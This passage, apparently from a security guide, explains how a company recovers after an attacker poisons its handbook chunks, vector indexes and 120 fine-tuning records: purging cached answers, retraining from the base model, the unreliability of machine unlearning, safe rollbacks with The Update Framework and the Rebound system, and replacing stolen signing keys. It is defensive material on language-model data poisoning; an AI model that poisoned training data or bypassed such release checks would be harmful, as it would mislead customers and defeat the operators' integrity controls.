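| 40 vectors | Recompute them from the new chunks |
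| Two indexes | Rebuild them from verified vectors and sign a new release |
| Cached answers | Delete them and let the cache refill |
| 120 training records | Remove them, or write and review replacements |
| Fine-tuned model | Withdraw it and retrain |

Repairing the text, vectors and indexes should take minutes, since even a laptop can embed 40 chunks in under a second.

The safest choice is to delete every cached answer that used either index or the fine-tuned model. Deleting only the answers that used one of the 40 chunks could miss some that are wrong. If the attacker removed a paragraph about refunds, some answers will have used a different chunk because the right one was missing, and their records won't mention `returns.txt`. If the assistant runs on the fine-tuned model, every answer from that model is also suspect. Before deleting the answers, the company should save a copy, since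 it may need to contact customers who received wrong information.

#### Retraining the model

Deleting the 120 records from the dataset doesn't remove their influence from the model. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint is safe only if it was saved before training reached the first bad record. If the training program shuffles 90,000 records, the first of the 120 will appear after about 750 records on average, less than 1% of the way through the first pass, so the company will usually have to start from the base model. It will also have to discard any compressed copies of the fine-tuned model.

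Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records without full retraining, but it isn't yet a reliable repair. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) both discuss a 2025 study in which Pawelczyk and colleagues gave unlearning methods the exact records that had poisoned a model, which a real company might not know. The methods still often failed to remove the bad behaviour, whereas a model retrained on clean data didn't show it.

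The new model also needs new tests. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried nine kinds of faulty or manipulated evidence on programs that decide whether a release may go ahead. A program that mainly checked for valid signatures on passing test results blocked three of the nine. Another, which also checked who had signed each result, when, and for which versions of the artifacts, blocked eight. The ninth was an undeclared dependency, which none of the programs could detect.

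### Returning to an earlier version on purpose

Sometimes the best repair is to go back to an earlier release. Suppose release 43 of the handbook index omits some safety warnings and the company wants to restore release 42. Clients that have loaded release 43 will reject release 42, because they refuse lower release numbers to prevent rollback attacks. A setting that lets clients accept lower numbers would solve the problem, but an attacker could use it too.

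The simplest solution is to publish the contents of release 42 as release 44. This works with The Update Framework because clients compare the version numbers of the signed metadata files, not the age of the content. The company signs a new list with the old digests and a higher version number, and clients accept it as an ordinary update. This also removes any useful corrections introduced in release 43, so someone should compare the two releases first.

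The new manifest doesn't show that the return to old content in release 44 is deliberate, and republishing doesn't prevent someone from publishing release 43 again later.

#### Rebound

The system that Burke and colleagues built to tie stored data to a hardware counter, called Rebound, closes both gaps. It also treats a rollback as a new version with old content, but a trusted program called the reference monitor controls the process:

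1. The monitor logs who asked for the rollback, why, and which version they want.
2. It checks that the person has permission and that nobody has withdrawn that version.
3. It checks the version's digest against the current sealed records.
4. It adds a new version with the old digest and a pointer to the original.
5. It logs the result, seals the updated records and raises the hardware counter.

If the machine crashes partway through, the previous state remains in force. For the handbook index, the records might look like this, with invented digests:

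| Version | Digest | Copied from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | `7c1f…` | – | Available |
| 43 | `e90b…` | – | Withdrawn |
| 44 | `7c1f…` | 42 | Current |

Rebound withdraws a version by adding a permanent record called a tombstone. A company can then delete the content and still have proof that the version existed. But a tombstone for a whole snapshot doesn't withdraw the individual files in it, so a company that finds one poisoned file should withdraw that file's version as well as the snapshot.

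Burke and colleagues tested Rebound in automated build pipelines for three programs, running each job ten times. A rollback took about 20 seconds, including less than one second for Rebound itself. Rebound also added less than a second to the time needed to build and deploy the two smaller programs. For the database SQLite, that time rose from about 220 to 230 seconds.

In separate tests, an operation took 0.5 to 1 second per file after about 100 releases of 25 files each. The paper suggests multiplying this by the number of files, so a 25-file rollback could take 12 to 25 seconds. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of less than one second, which may apply only to short histories or small releases. Updating one file took at least 0.4 seconds, about ten times as long as in Nimble, an earlier system that doesn't support deliberate rollbacks. The researchers attribute much of the delay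 to the software library they used for the log.

Rebound can't stop an authorised employee from ordering a harmful rollback, though the log will record who ordered it. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring approval from two of three people for sensitive operations, but leave the design of such rules to others.

For the handbook index, republishing under a higher number is probably enough. The company can add the original release number and the reason to the signed manifest. It can also keep a signed list of withdrawn digests and have the publishing program reject any release that contains one. Rebound makes more sense for a company that doesn't trust its storage provider or has to prove its full history to an auditor.

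### After a stolen signing key

If someone steals the key that signs release manifests, the company has to replace the key and work out which releases it can still trust. With The Update Framework, recovery goes like this:

1. The holders of the root keys sign a new root file that lists a replacement key and leaves out the stolen one. Clients that receive it stop accepting manifests signed only with the stolen key.
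2. The company compares each release it wants to keep with digests recorded before the theft, in an offline backup or an append-only log. The date in a manifest isn't evidence, because the thief can write any date.
3. It signs the releases that match with the new key and publishes new snapshot and timestamp files.
4. It runs a lineage search from every release that it can't account for.

Signing everything in storage again without step 2 would approve the thief's forgeries.

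The thief may also have inflated clients' saved version numbers in a fast-forward attack. Replacing only the manifest key doesn't clear those numbers, so the company should also replace the timestamp or snapshot key, even if nobody stole that key.

A company with its own update system needs another way to reset the saved version number, and that reset should require a separate offline key. If the ordinary signing key could authorise the reset, anyone who stole that key could lower the number and bring back old releases.

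An attacker who controls the download server can withhold the new root file, and clients will keep trusting the stolen key until their current root file expires. So the company should also send the new file by another route, such as its deployment system.

Stolen root keys are more serious. If the thief has too few keys to sign a root file alone, the company can replace them in the usual way. If the thief has enough, The Update Framework advises assuming that the thief has taken over the affected machines, and describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible". A company with only a few such machines can still wipe them, reinstall the software from a trusted source and install a new root file by hand.
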